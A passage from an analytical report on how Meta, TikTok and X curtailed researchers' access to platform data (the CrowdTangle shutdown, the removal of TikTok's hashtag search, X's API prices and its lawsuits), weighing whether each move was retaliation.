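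Most of the unpublished report was as bland as the published one, which supports Facebook's claim that politics is a small part of the feed. But internal emails showed that executives had worried about the publicity. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had expected the report to attract attention and "there were fixes to the system we wanted to make". Schultz preferred curated reports but had at first argued for publishing this one. Facebook released it after the criticism.

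The quarterly report could not replace CrowdTangle. It listed the top 20 entries for one country, weeks after the quarter ended, so a fact-checker could not use it to follow a rumor as it spread.

### From neglect to shutdown

Meta stopped admitting new users to CrowdTangle in January 2022, nine months after it had dispersed the tool's staff. It cited "staffing constraints", Euronews' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022) reported. By that summer the tool had gone 16 months without an update and was often failing. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*, which drew partly on reporting by Bloomberg, added that Meta had started a formal process to close it in February 2022. Meta paused that process while the European Union was negotiating the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to give researchers access to public data. When Poynter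 asked that August whether it planned to remove the tool, Meta would not answer.

On 14 March 2024, Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle in five months. A spokesperson told reporters that using CrowdTangle to research misinformation "may have caused confusion, as it was not designed to measure 'reach'", according to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024). Meta offered researchers the Meta Content Library as a replacement.

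The closing date fell less than three months before the American presidential election, timing that Silverman called "incredibly irresponsible". The Mozilla Foundation and several dozen other signatories asked Meta in March to keep the tool running until January 2025. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that another coalition, which included Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar request in May. More than 50,000 people eventually signed letters and petitions. American lawmakers from both parties raised concerns, as did the European Commission, which had opened a case against Meta partly over the closure.

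Meta closed CrowdTangle on the date it had announced. Clegg, by then its president of global affairs, called the Content Library "a very good-faith effort" (quoted in Kerr, 2024, *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*).

### The Meta Content Library

The Content Library has two parts. One is a website where researchers can search public posts, much as they did in CrowdTangle. The other is an API for people who can program in Python or R. API users must do their analysis in a "clean room", a secure online workspace from which they can export results such as charts but not the posts themselves.

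The largest change was in who could get access. CrowdTangle was free and had no application process. To use the Content Library, users must belong to an academic institution or a nonprofit whose main purpose or core activity is scientific or public interest research. Meta also admitted its partner fact-checking organizations. It excluded commercial newsrooms and referred them to its business analytics and to paid services such as NewsWhip, so a reporter doing Roose's job would not qualify. The nonprofit Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote in *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* that it was unsure whether its own newsroom would qualify.

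Those who did qualify often had to wait. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed CrowdTangle's users in May 2024 and received 36 responses, which *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) summarizes. Eleven respondents had applied to the Content Library, and four had access. The responses show that some people were about to lose CrowdTangle before they had the Content Library, but a survey that small, by a group campaigning against the closure, can't establish a rejection rate. A French body, the Secure Data Access Center, now reviews applications. According to Meta's *Get access* page, the review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing takes about as long again.

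Meta has improved the tool considerably since it announced the shutdown:

| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Followers an unverified personal Instagram account needs to be included | 50,000 | 100 |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram | Also Threads and WhatsApp Channels |
| Text of comments | No | Yes, on Facebook and Instagram |
| Search for words inside images | No | Yes, for roughly the last 180 days |
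| Downloads from the website | None | Posts by large or verified accounts |

According to Meta's changelog, the follower minimum fell to 25,000 in April 2024, 1,000 that November and 100 a year later. When CrowdTangle closed, the Content Library still left out unverified Facebook profiles with fewer than 25,000 followers, but they too now need only 100. Lower minimums matter because a rumor may start with somebody who has a few hundred followers.

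Downloading is still much more restricted. Researchers can export posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers, and from profiles and Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000. They can view everything else but not export it, and they can't download anything from the API. Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API*, by a team that tested an early version in late 2023, describes the practical effects. The testers could not use Gephi, a standard program for mapping networks, and many language-processing tools would not run because they needed outside files. Meta deleted saved work after 30 days. Researchers who reran an analysis might get a different result because users had removed posts in the meantime, and journal reviewers could not inspect the data.

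Still, the testers found that the Content Library searched far more public material than CrowdTangle had, although outside researchers have since audited how much of that material a search returns. The Content Library also shows view counts, the kind of figure Facebook had accused Roose of ignoring, on posts with more than 100 views, and can sort posts by them. Meta counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, including repeat views by the same person, so the figure is closer to The Markup's measure than to reach. A qualified researcher can now rank posts by engagement and by views and compare the lists, which nobody outside the company could do in 2020.

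Meta argues that the new system is more comprehensive and legally safer. Its *CrowdTangle* notice says the Content Library is designed to meet new regulatory requirements while maintaining "rigorous privacy and security standards". After Cambridge Analytica, a company has good reason to keep data where it can see it. The argument is strongest for people with 100 followers, who may not expect a stranger to keep a copy of a post they later delete. It is much weaker for politicians and large pages, and Meta conceded this when it allowed exports from big accounts.

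Privacy is also the reason for a rule limiting what users can publish. Meta doesn't review papers before publication, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the terms allowed only "research outputs" such as graphs and tables, and no personal data. A user who found a named person inciting violence could therefore publish a count of the posts but not name their author.

### The evidence for retaliation

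The emails make the evidence of retaliation stronger here than in the NYU case. In them, senior executives complained that CrowdTangle was producing negative news stories, and one executive, Schultz, recommended giving outsiders less data to search. No one orders the breakup of the team in the published messages. Osborne's explanation, that executives were discussing how to answer the press, fits some of the messages but fits Schultz's recommendation less well.

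The timing also suggests that the lists contributed to the break-up, which came nine months after Roose started his account and about seven months after Pinette's email. The final shutdown is harder to attribute to the lists because it came three years later, when Meta also had a European law to comply with. But if Meta began the closure in early 2022 and then paused it because of that law, the law can't have been the original cause.

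Meta's stated reasons changed over the years, and some were weaker than others. Meta was right that CrowdTangle did not measure reach, but Facebook could have added reach and chose not to after a test produced unwelcome results. Meta also caused the staff shortage it cited. It pointed to regulation as well, but the Digital Services Act required it to provide access to public data and did not require it to remove a tool that already did so. Cost is a more plausible reason for not running two systems indefinitely, and Silverman acknowledged that transparency takes substantial resources and carries legal risk. But cost doesn't explain why Meta refused to wait five months until after an election.

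Everyone lost CrowdTangle on the same day, so Meta didn't single out Roose or any other critic. But journalists had produced the "press cycles" Boland described, and commercial newsrooms were the main group Meta excluded from the replacement. Meta can partly defend this by pointing to the European rules, which provide access for researchers and civil society groups but contain little about reporters. Those rules are only a minimum, though, and Meta could have admitted newsrooms voluntarily, as it had for years.

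Embarrassment over the findings was probably one reason Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021. The evidence that it caused the 2024 shutdown is weaker. The replacement does little to show that Meta wanted to hide everything, because it is now better than CrowdTangle in several respects for academics who get access. But a newspaper that wants to know which posts Americans are seeing today has no equivalent from Meta, and must pay another company or wait for the quarterly list.

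## TikTok removes the hashtag counts its critics had used

Meta took more than three years to close CrowdTangle, but in December 2023 TikTok removed a public search tool four days after researchers had used it to accuse the company of favoring the Chinese government. TikTok then said people had misused the tool. The study had serious flaws, so TikTok had a better complaint about the research than Facebook had about Ad Observer.

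### Counting posts on two platforms

The Network Contagion Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies online threats, published *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* with a center at Rutgers University on 21 December 2023. At the time, TikTok was owned by ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American politicians were debating whether to ban the app or force a sale. The institute wanted to know whether TikTok had unusually few posts on subjects that Beijing censors.

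It borrowed the idea from TikTok, which had defended itself that November with hashtag counts from its American rivals when critics accused it of promoting pro-Palestinian videos. *Young Americans are turning against Israel*, an opinion article in The Forward, quotes some of these counts: Instagram had 5.7 million posts tagged #FreePalestine and 214,000 tagged #standwithIsrael. If the same imbalance existed on Instagram, TikTok's algorithm was probably not the cause.

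Between 8 and 12 December the institute looked up hashtags in TikTok's Creative Center, a site that shows advertisers which hashtags are popular, and on Instagram's Explore pages. For each topic it divided the number of Instagram posts by the number of TikTok posts. Instagram had more users, so the institute expected a ratio of between 1.5 and 2. The ratio was about 2 for pop culture hashtags and slightly higher for American politics, but the ratios for other topics were further from the expected range. The table also includes three figures for single hashtags from a summary by Newser, a news digest.

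| Hashtags | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| #TaylorSwift | 2.2 |
| Pro-Palestinian | 1.3 |
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 |
| Pro-Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| #TiananmenSquare | 57 |
| #HongKongProtests | 206 |
| Support for Kashmir | Less than 0.002 |

For Tibet, the institute added up the posts under the three most common hashtags on each platform and found 37.7 on Instagram for every one on TikTok. The ratio for pop-culture posts was two to one, so TikTok had about a nineteenth as many Tibet posts as expected for its size.

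The result for Kashmir was the opposite. TikTok's counter showed more than 225 million posts under #standwithkashmir, nearly ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in the sample. The institute doubted that so much activity could be organic, but a faulty counter seems at least as likely an explanation as inorganic activity.

The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the interests of the Chinese government, and added that more research was needed.

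### Why the ratios prove little

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the most detailed criticism. It mainly objected that the counts were all-time totals. Instagram started in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so anything people posted about heavily before 2017 will look rare on TikTok. Cato noted that Google searches for Tibet had jumped in April 2008 and December 2016. The 2016 jump supports its objection, but the 2008 jump came before either platform existed.

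Cato also objected that the platforms' users differ in age. The largest group of American TikTok users was aged 10 to 19, and the largest group on Instagram was aged 25 to 34. People who were students during the Tibetan uprising of 2008 may still post about Tibet, while many TikTok users were too young to remember it.

Geography also affects the hashtag counts. India, home to the Dalai Lama and the Tibetan government in exile, banned TikTok in 2020, and TikTok withdrew from Hong Kong the same year. Many of the people most likely to post about Tibet or the Hong Kong protests could therefore use Instagram but not TikTok. The Network Contagion Research Institute also chose some hashtags with little political content. Its Taiwan list included #amazingtaiwan and #taiwanlife, which tourists use.

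These objections don't discredit every figure. The platforms' different ages can't explain much of the gap on Ukraine, because most posts supporting Ukraine presumably date from after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, when both platforms were well established. Differences between users might explain it, but nobody could tell from the totals. Cato accepted that TikTok might still be manipulating its algorithm, and asked for a study that counted posts on both platforms over the same period.

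TikTok has gone further and called the study debunked. A Canadian member of parliament replied that the researchers had used TikTok's own method, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. That is only partly right, because although both used hashtag totals, TikTok compared two sides of one conflict, so a platform's age and size would affect both sides in roughly the same way. The institute compared Tibet with Taylor Swift, and interest in them has risen and fallen at quite different times.

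### The search function disappears

In an addendum to its report, quoted in Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*, the institute said TikTok had removed hashtag search from the Creative Center on Christmas Day without explanation. TikTok had also disabled direct access to some of the hashtags the institute had tracked, including ones about American politics.

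The New York Times first reported the change, and TikTok confirmed it to the newspaper. A spokesperson said that some people and organizations had "misused the Center’s search function to draw inaccurate conclusions", so TikTok was changing features to have people use the site for its intended purpose.

The American political hashtags whose counts TikTok removed were part of the study's neutral comparison group, which served as evidence that TikTok and Instagram normally differ by a factor of about two. A critic who suspected the institute of picking convenient examples could no longer look up others. The institute had written that nobody could recover the exact counts from those five days in December but that others could repeat the exercise, which became impossible within a week.

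### Later studies without the counts

Researchers from Rutgers and the institute later called the hashtag study preliminary and tried a different design. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025), they opened 24 new accounts on each of three platforms, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024 they searched for four terms and collected up to 300 results for each. Analysts then judged whether each video was critical of the Chinese Communist Party, favorable to it, neutral or irrelevant.

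| Search term | Critical results on TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% |

TikTok also returned far more irrelevant videos for most terms. For Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, irrelevant videos made up 69% of TikTok's results, compared with 7% on Instagram and 2% on YouTube.

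This is much better evidence than the hashtag ratios because the accounts had the same stated age and country on every platform, and the researchers recorded what a user would see. But a search can return few critical videos either because the platform hides them or because people have posted few. Finkelstein and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at likes. On TikTok, critical videos averaged about 114,000 likes and favorable ones 28,000, yet the searches returned 250 favorable videos and 84 critical ones. They took this as a sign of suppression, since platforms usually promote what users like.

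However, the averages cover only videos that the search returned. If TikTok held few critical videos and showed mainly the popular ones, the result would look much the same. The coding also leaned toward finding propaganda. For example, a scenic picture of Tiananmen Square counted as favorable if it didn't mention the massacre. The paper lists several other limits, including that its methods can't distinguish deliberate suppression from an unintended effect of TikTok's design.

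A Polish study had mixed findings. In *Algorithm Manipulation*, Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026) adapted the method for Polish users and collected about 9,600 search results between July and October 2025. Only 1% of the results for Xinjiang were critical of China, compared with 77% of those for "Tiananmen Square massacre". For "re-education camps in China", 89% were unrelated to the subject.

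Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may tolerate criticism over Tiananmen as a "safety valve" to deflect accusations of bias. That may be so, but if both critical results and missing results count as signs of manipulation, it is hard to see what evidence would count against manipulation. They also had no comparison platform, and acknowledge that they can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of the many propaganda accounts on TikTok.

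To tell whether missing videos were hidden or never posted, a researcher would want to know how many exist as well as how many a search returns. The Creative Center had provided a rough count of how many existed.

### TikTok's Research API

By then TikTok had an official alternative, its Research API. In June 2023 it accepted applications only from employees of nonprofit academic institutions in the United States. It opened the API to European academics that July, although Times Higher Education's *Researchers welcome easier access to TikTok data ‘goldmine’* (2023) reported concern that the company might also extend its veto on publications. Rutgers staff could have applied when the search function disappeared, but the institute, its critics at Cato and journalists were not eligible.

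For researchers with access, the API is in some ways a better tool. According to TikTok's *Codebook*, it gives each video's hashtags, creation date and country code, so a researcher could count Tibet posts for a fixed period, as Cato wanted, and compare countries. But it lists no totals for hashtags, so researchers have to collect the videos and count them, and TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of 100,000 records a day. At that rate, counting a hashtag with 50,000 videos would take an afternoon, and counting #standwithkashmir would take more than six years if it really had 225 million.

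The API also leaves out every video from Canada and creators under 18, a serious gap on a platform with so many teenagers. View counts can be up to ten days out of date. Independent tests have found further gaps in the data the API returns. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was making access too burdensome.

TikTok has since widened eligibility. As of December 2026, TikTok's *Research Tools* page sets these rules:

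| Applicant | Access |
|---|---|
| Universities in the United States, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | Can apply |
| Nonprofit research bodies in the European Union | Can apply |
| Nonprofits in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | Trial with selected researchers |
| Universities and nonprofits in Brazil | Can apply, for studies of young people's safety online |

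Applicants must disclose their funding, pass an ethical review and show that they need the data for a particular project. Nonprofits outside universities have to work inside TikTok's secure computing environment, where the limit is 5,000 records a day during the test stage. Commercial newsrooms still have no way to get access.

The rules for American universities are still in place after a change of ownership, at least in writing. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance kept just under 20%, according to Fortune (2026), while Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that TikTok issued separate US terms, including those for developers.

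It is unclear how many American applicants get access. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, note that there is little public data on the outcome of applications anywhere. The number would be useful to know because the sale created a natural experiment that researchers with access could study. If Chinese ownership had been holding back posts about Tibet or the Uyghurs, those posts might become easier to find in the United States than in countries where ByteDance remains in charge.

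### Can a bad study justify removing the data?

TikTok could reasonably argue that it had built the Creative Center for advertisers, who want to know what is popular and have little use for a fair comparison with Instagram. A company has no duty to maintain a marketing tool for a purpose it never intended. The totals also had no dates or countries attached, and people would probably have kept misreading them.

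If all-time totals mislead, TikTok could have added dates or published its own comparison for a fixed period. Instead, it removed the search, which left the disputed ratios in circulation and took away the easiest way for both its critics and its defenders to check them. TikTok had also relied on hashtag totals in its own defense six weeks earlier, which makes it hard to accept that they were too unreliable for others to look up.

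This is the clearest case so far in its timing. TikTok acted four days after publication, over Christmas, and never claimed to have planned the change earlier. No internal documents have emerged, but there is some evidence of motive in TikTok's public statement, in which the company said it changed the tool because of the conclusions people had drawn from it. Facebook, by contrast, said it banned the New York University team over privacy, and Meta gave several reasons for closing CrowdTangle.

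That makes the closure retaliatory, even if the finding was wrong. TikTok would presumably answer that it objected to the error rather than the embarrassment. But it disabled hashtags that the institute had been tracking, which counts against that explanation. Still, everyone lost the search function at once, and there is no sign that TikTok punished the researchers themselves.

A university team with Research API access and enough time could now do a better study than the institute did. But reporters and unaffiliated critics, who could check a hashtag in seconds in early December 2023, could not do such a study.

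## Twitter, now X, prices out academics and sues researchers

Twitter had for years been the easiest large platform to study. Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion in October 2022, and the following February it announced that it would end free access for researchers and charge for almost all of its data. In July 2023, Musk renamed the company X, and it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about the platform.

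### What academics lost

Twitter opened its API in September 2006, six months after the site itself. Academics could eventually search the full archive and collect a monthly allowance of posts for free. *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald, puts that allowance at about 10 million posts, while Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) puts it at 100 million. The larger figure was about 1% of all posts, the size of a live sample Twitter also gave away, so the two figures may describe different products.

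Politicians and journalists used Twitter heavily, which made it valuable for studying public debate. Researchers also used its API to build tools such as Indiana University's Botometer, which detected automated accounts. Musk cited Botometer when he discussed how many bots Twitter had. By December 2023, Botometer was effectively defunct, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas.

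Bruns (2024) observed in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* that academics had studied Twitter more than its popularity with ordinary users perhaps justified.

Twitter gave a week's notice of the change, then postponed it repeatedly and announced final prices on 29 March 2023. After complaints, it kept a free API, but only for publishing posts. The company said it was "looking at new ways to continue serving" academics (The Verge, *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, 2023), but it began cutting off those who didn't pay. Rebekah Tromble, a George Washington University researcher whose earlier work Twitter had partly funded, stopped studying the platform.

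### The price of a thousand posts

The table shows what Twitter charged for each 2023 plan and what a researcher would have paid at that rate to keep collecting 10 million posts a month. The Pro and Enterprise allowances come from *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026*, an unofficial guide, and are less certain than the prices.

| Plan | Monthly price | Posts per month | Price per 1,000 posts | Yearly cost of the old allowance |
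|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic API | Free | 10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 | $10 | $1.2 million |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million | $5 | $600,000 |
| Enterprise (cheapest) | $42,000 | 50 million | $0.84 | $504,000 |

The Basic and Pro totals would apply only if a researcher could buy 1,000 Basic subscriptions or ten Pro ones. In practice, a researcher who needed the old allowance would have had to buy a plan five times larger, for at least $504,000 a year.

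Small customers paid by far the most per post. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research complained in an open letter that academics could no longer follow even the 535 members of the US Congress. A Basic subscription would have covered fewer than 19 posts a month from each member.

Large projects also lost a cheap source of data. Twitter had sold researchers a live sample of a tenth of all posts, about a billion a month. The Coalition calculated that the most expensive Enterprise plan, at $210,000 a month, cost about 400 times as much as the sample and supplied a fifth as many posts.

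X changed its API pricing again in 2026, after raising the Basic plan to $200. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, found that the developer terms of April 2026 replaced the $200 and $5,000 plans with charges for each item. The terms describe the new system as meant for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and don't mention research. X charges $5 per thousand posts read. Xpoz (2026), which sells access to social media data, found that price unchanged in October.

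| Posts needed in one month | Cheapest single plan in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 3 million | $42,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 million | $42,000 | By negotiation |

Small and medium-sized studies are therefore much cheaper than they were in 2023. A doctoral student could probably afford $500 for a month's data. X limits these customers to 3 million posts a month, and buying that many every month would cost $180,000 a year. Anyone who wants the old academic allowance needs an Enterprise contract, and X's *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans* lists no price for one.

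Under its new prices, X charges again when a customer requests the same post on another day, so repeatedly checking which posts have disappeared is expensive. X also sells counts of posts for no more than one cent per request. Researchers can use these to see how often a word appears without buying every post that contains it, much as TikTok's critics once looked up hashtags. But a count can't show whether people are using a slur or condemning it, so anyone measuring hate speech still has to read a sample of posts.

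### The Coalition's survey

At Reuters' request, the Coalition tried to measure the damage in September 2023. It emailed a questionnaire to its more than 300 members and to several academic mailing lists, and 167 researchers from universities and civil society groups answered.

| What happened to the project | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | 30 |
| Stalled | 47 |
| Moved to another platform | 27 |
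| Continued | 47 |

In total, 104 of 151 projects (69%) stopped or left X. Bruns' notes on a later talk, apparently about the same survey, give a figure of about 60%. Even some researchers who had continued said they would struggle to collect new data. Most respondents said they cancelled or paused their work because of the API changes.

One of the stalled projects was about child safety. Tim Weninger, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that his team was "flying blind" as it tried to track information operations linked to China. Researchers who left X mostly went to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. Lukito, who helped run the survey, said some researchers had tried to study hate speech with the paid plans but got too few posts to generalize from.

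People whose projects had collapsed had more reason to answer than people whose work was unaffected, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of all Twitter research stopped. The number of affected projects is more useful, as a minimum. Unless respondents misreported their own work, at least 104 stopped or moved, and researchers who never saw the questionnaire may have abandoned others.

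In the same survey, 104 of the 167 respondents (62%) worried that they might face legal action over their findings or their use of data. The match with the earlier figure of 104 is a coincidence. The figures Reuters published don't support the claim in Bruns' notes that more than half of researchers cancelled projects because they feared a lawsuit, since someone who worried about being sued may have stopped work because of the price. The Coalition sent its questionnaire about six weeks after X sued the Center, when the fear was probably at its strongest.

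### Why Twitter raised its prices

A former employee told Reuters that Twitter ended free academic access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. This is the only evidence from inside the company about the decision, and it suggests the motive was not retaliation. The employee was anonymous and feared a backlash from Musk, so had little obvious reason to protect him.

The company's finances support this account. In every month after Musk took over, X's American advertising revenue was at least 55% lower than a year earlier. He began cutting costs almost immediately and laid off thousands of people, including staff who worked on the research tools.

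However, Twitter can't have expected much money from academics, since few could pay $42,000 a month. It could have charged businesses and kept a free plan for universities. Vetting academics would have cost money, but Twitter had run such a program before. The Coalition said Twitter did not consult its advisory board of academic researchers. The need for money explains why Twitter started charging, but does not fully explain why it offered academics no discount. Either indifference or hostility to research would explain that.

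Competition for AI training data may also have encouraged X to charge. Mimizuka and colleagues give it as one reason platforms in general restricted their APIs. In July 2023 X sued Bright Data, a company it accused of scraping and selling millions of X's records, and unnamed defendants it accused of overloading its servers. But X's API prices look more like an attempt to sell data in bulk than to stop bulk collection, because an Enterprise customer that used its full allowance paid about a twelfth as much per post as a Basic subscriber. X now also gives larger API customers credits for the models of xAI, Musk's AI company.

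The timing of the price rise is weak evidence of motive, because critical findings had appeared since Musk's first weeks in charge and almost any date would have followed one. Transit agencies and emergency responders lost free access along with academics, so Twitter did not single out its critics. Its failure to offer academics a replacement did great harm to research, but is consistent with cost-cutting as well as hostility. EU law requires X to give qualified researchers access, and the European Commission has fined it partly for failing to do so.

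On this evidence, the price rise was probably not retaliatory. The former employee's explanation fits X's lawsuits less well, although they were also partly about money. X argued that its critics had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising, and needing revenue could itself give a company a reason to silence research.

### What the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported

The Center campaigns against hate and disinformation on social media, and has organizations in the United States and Britain. X's lawsuit concerned three of the Center's publications. The first, in March 2021, before Musk bought Twitter, found that twelve people were responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content circulating on social media. In November 2022 the Center challenged Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen since he took over, reporting that hateful language had risen in the week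 in question.

The third, "Toxic Twitter", appeared on 9 February 2023. Musk had restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. The Center picked ten that were known for hateful posts or conspiracy theories, and estimated that they would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising.

X disputed such findings much as Facebook had disputed Kevin Roose's lists. It said that 99% of the posts people saw were "healthy", but that figure measured views, while the Center had counted posts in its November article. Both could be right if hateful posts became more common but few people saw them. X attributed its figure to Sprinklr, a company that monitors social media for brands. Sprinklr declined to confirm the figure to Reuters and said it had taken no part in X's recent reports. It pointed instead to its own finding that toxic posts received a third as many views as others, which supports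 X's general point but doesn't establish the 99% figure.

For "Toxic Twitter," the Center had collected 9,615 public posts from the ten accounts with SNScrape, a free program that runs searches on the site and saves the results. Those posts would cost about $48 at X's 2026 prices. The two earlier publications used data from Brandwatch, a commercial service that licensed it from Twitter. According to X, the Center was not a Brandwatch customer and had borrowed a login from one, the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit.

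X's complaint about the borrowed login was stronger than its complaint about scraping. Scraping a few thousand public posts is similar to what any visitor could do by hand, but if X's account is right, the Center used the login to access a paid service it wasn't entitled to use.

### X's claims and the dismissal

X sued the Center on 31 July 2023 and added the Climate Foundation as a defendant a week later. It alleged that the Center had broken its contract with Twitter by scraping. It also alleged that the Center's use of the Brandwatch login violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and, in two overlapping claims, that the Center had caused Brandwatch to break its own contract with X. X did not sue for defamation, but it said that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the Center's publications and that it had lost "at least tens of millions of dollars".

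In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case against the Center in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024). A California law lets defendants sued over speech on a public issue ask for an early ruling, and the plaintiff must show that it will probably win. Breyer applied this law to every claim except the federal hacking claim, which he considered under the ordinary rules. At this stage he assumed that X's factual allegations were true.

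The contract claim matters most to other researchers because bans on scraping are common. The Center had accepted Twitter's terms when it opened an account in 2019. Breyer ruled that X couldn't recover the money it wanted even if the Center had broken those terms. He did not decide whether it had.

One problem with X's claim for damages was that California contract law generally limits them to losses the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement. In 2019 Musk did not own Twitter, and the company had policies for limiting harmful posts. The Center could not have foreseen that Twitter would restore the banned accounts, or that a report about them would cost the company tens of millions of dollars. X's lawyers replied that the company warns users in its terms that policies may change. Breyer answered that, by that logic, every policy change would be foreseeable and the limit on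 damages would have no effect.

His other reason was the First Amendment, which makes defamation hard to prove in cases like this one. X would have to show that a statement was false, and that the publisher knew it was or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts do not let plaintiffs avoid this burden by suing on other grounds for the damage a publication did to their reputation. Breyer relied partly on a 1999 case in which an appeals court refused to compensate the supermarket chain Food Lion for sales it lost after a television network's undercover report on its food handling. X's claim had the same problem, because X wanted the money that advertisers had withheld after reading the Center's work. Its lawyers conceded that X had alleged no loss that it would still have suffered if the Center had scraped the posts and published nothing.

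X then asked to add other costs, including new defenses against scraping and staff time that its lawyers put at dozens of hours, possibly over a hundred. These costs would not have depended on what the Center published. But "Toxic Twitter" had named the program and said how many posts it had collected, so Breyer saw little for X to investigate. He also found it implausible that collecting fewer than 10,000 public posts had strained X's systems, and contrasted the case with X's complaint against Bright Data.

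The hacking claim failed because the law requires a loss from technical harm, such as corrupted files. The Center hadn't corrupted any, and X itself said in its complaint that the data was on servers that Brandwatch used. On the claims about Brandwatch's contract, Breyer reasoned that any failure to secure the data must have happened before the Center could access it, so the Center hadn't caused the failure.

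Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He also suspected that X wanted to amend its complaint partly to make the Center spend more on lawyers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported the Center in court, welcomed the ruling as protection for researchers who scrape. The protection is useful but narrower than that description suggests. Breyer didn't decide whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against researchers, or whether borrowing a login counts as unauthorized access. A company could still sue over scraping that slowed its servers. A researcher who opened an account after Musk's changes would also find it harder to argue that X's losses were unforeseeable, but would still have the constitutional defense.

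In November 2024, X introduced terms of service that set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms by accessing more than a million in 24 hours. That is $15 per thousand, three times what X now charges for API access. The clause could help X with the problem of foreseeability, because users have agreed to the sum in advance. It would not have applied to the Center's 9,615 posts, but it could ruin a university team that scraped on the scale of the old academic API.

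### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to go further than Breyer had. They argued that California's public policy should prevent a company from enforcing a scraping ban against journalists and researchers who work in the public interest. They also defended using the borrowed login against the hacking claim. If breaking a company's password rules were hacking, they wrote, families who share passwords could be criminals.

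The court heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If the judges uphold the dismissal only because X's losses were unforeseeable, companies could try to get around the ruling by rewriting their terms, but a First Amendment ruling would be harder to avoid.

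### Media Matters

In November 2023 X also sued Media Matters, an American nonprofit that monitors the media, in a federal court in Texas after the group reported that advertisements from major brands were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. Musk had threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X accused the group of manufacturing the pairings. X had a legitimate argument about method, because an advertisement that appears beside a neo-Nazi post in a test account proves that the pairing is possible, but not that many users see it. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an investigation of Media Matters. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the investigation after finding evidence of "retaliatory animus" by the regulator, as described in Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The ruling doesn't establish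 X's motives for suing.

### Were the lawsuits retaliation?

X sued the Center almost six months after "Toxic Twitter", and that timing alone would be weak evidence that the report prompted the lawsuit. X acted much faster against Media Matters. Musk publicly threatened the group and X sued it in the same month that its report came out.

The best evidence of motive is in X's complaint against the Center. X said it was suing over data security, but spent much of the complaint attacking the Center's conclusions and claimed damages for their effect on advertisers. The security explanation also looked weak when Breyer examined it, because the scraped posts were public and involved no passwords or private details. X's lawyers argued that users want to be able to delete what they have written. That is a reasonable concern about archives in general, but it is less persuasive for ten accounts whose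 posts had appeared on screens 2.5 billion times. Breyer judged X's purpose from the complaint and one hearing, without internal documents or witnesses, but most of the evidence came from X itself.

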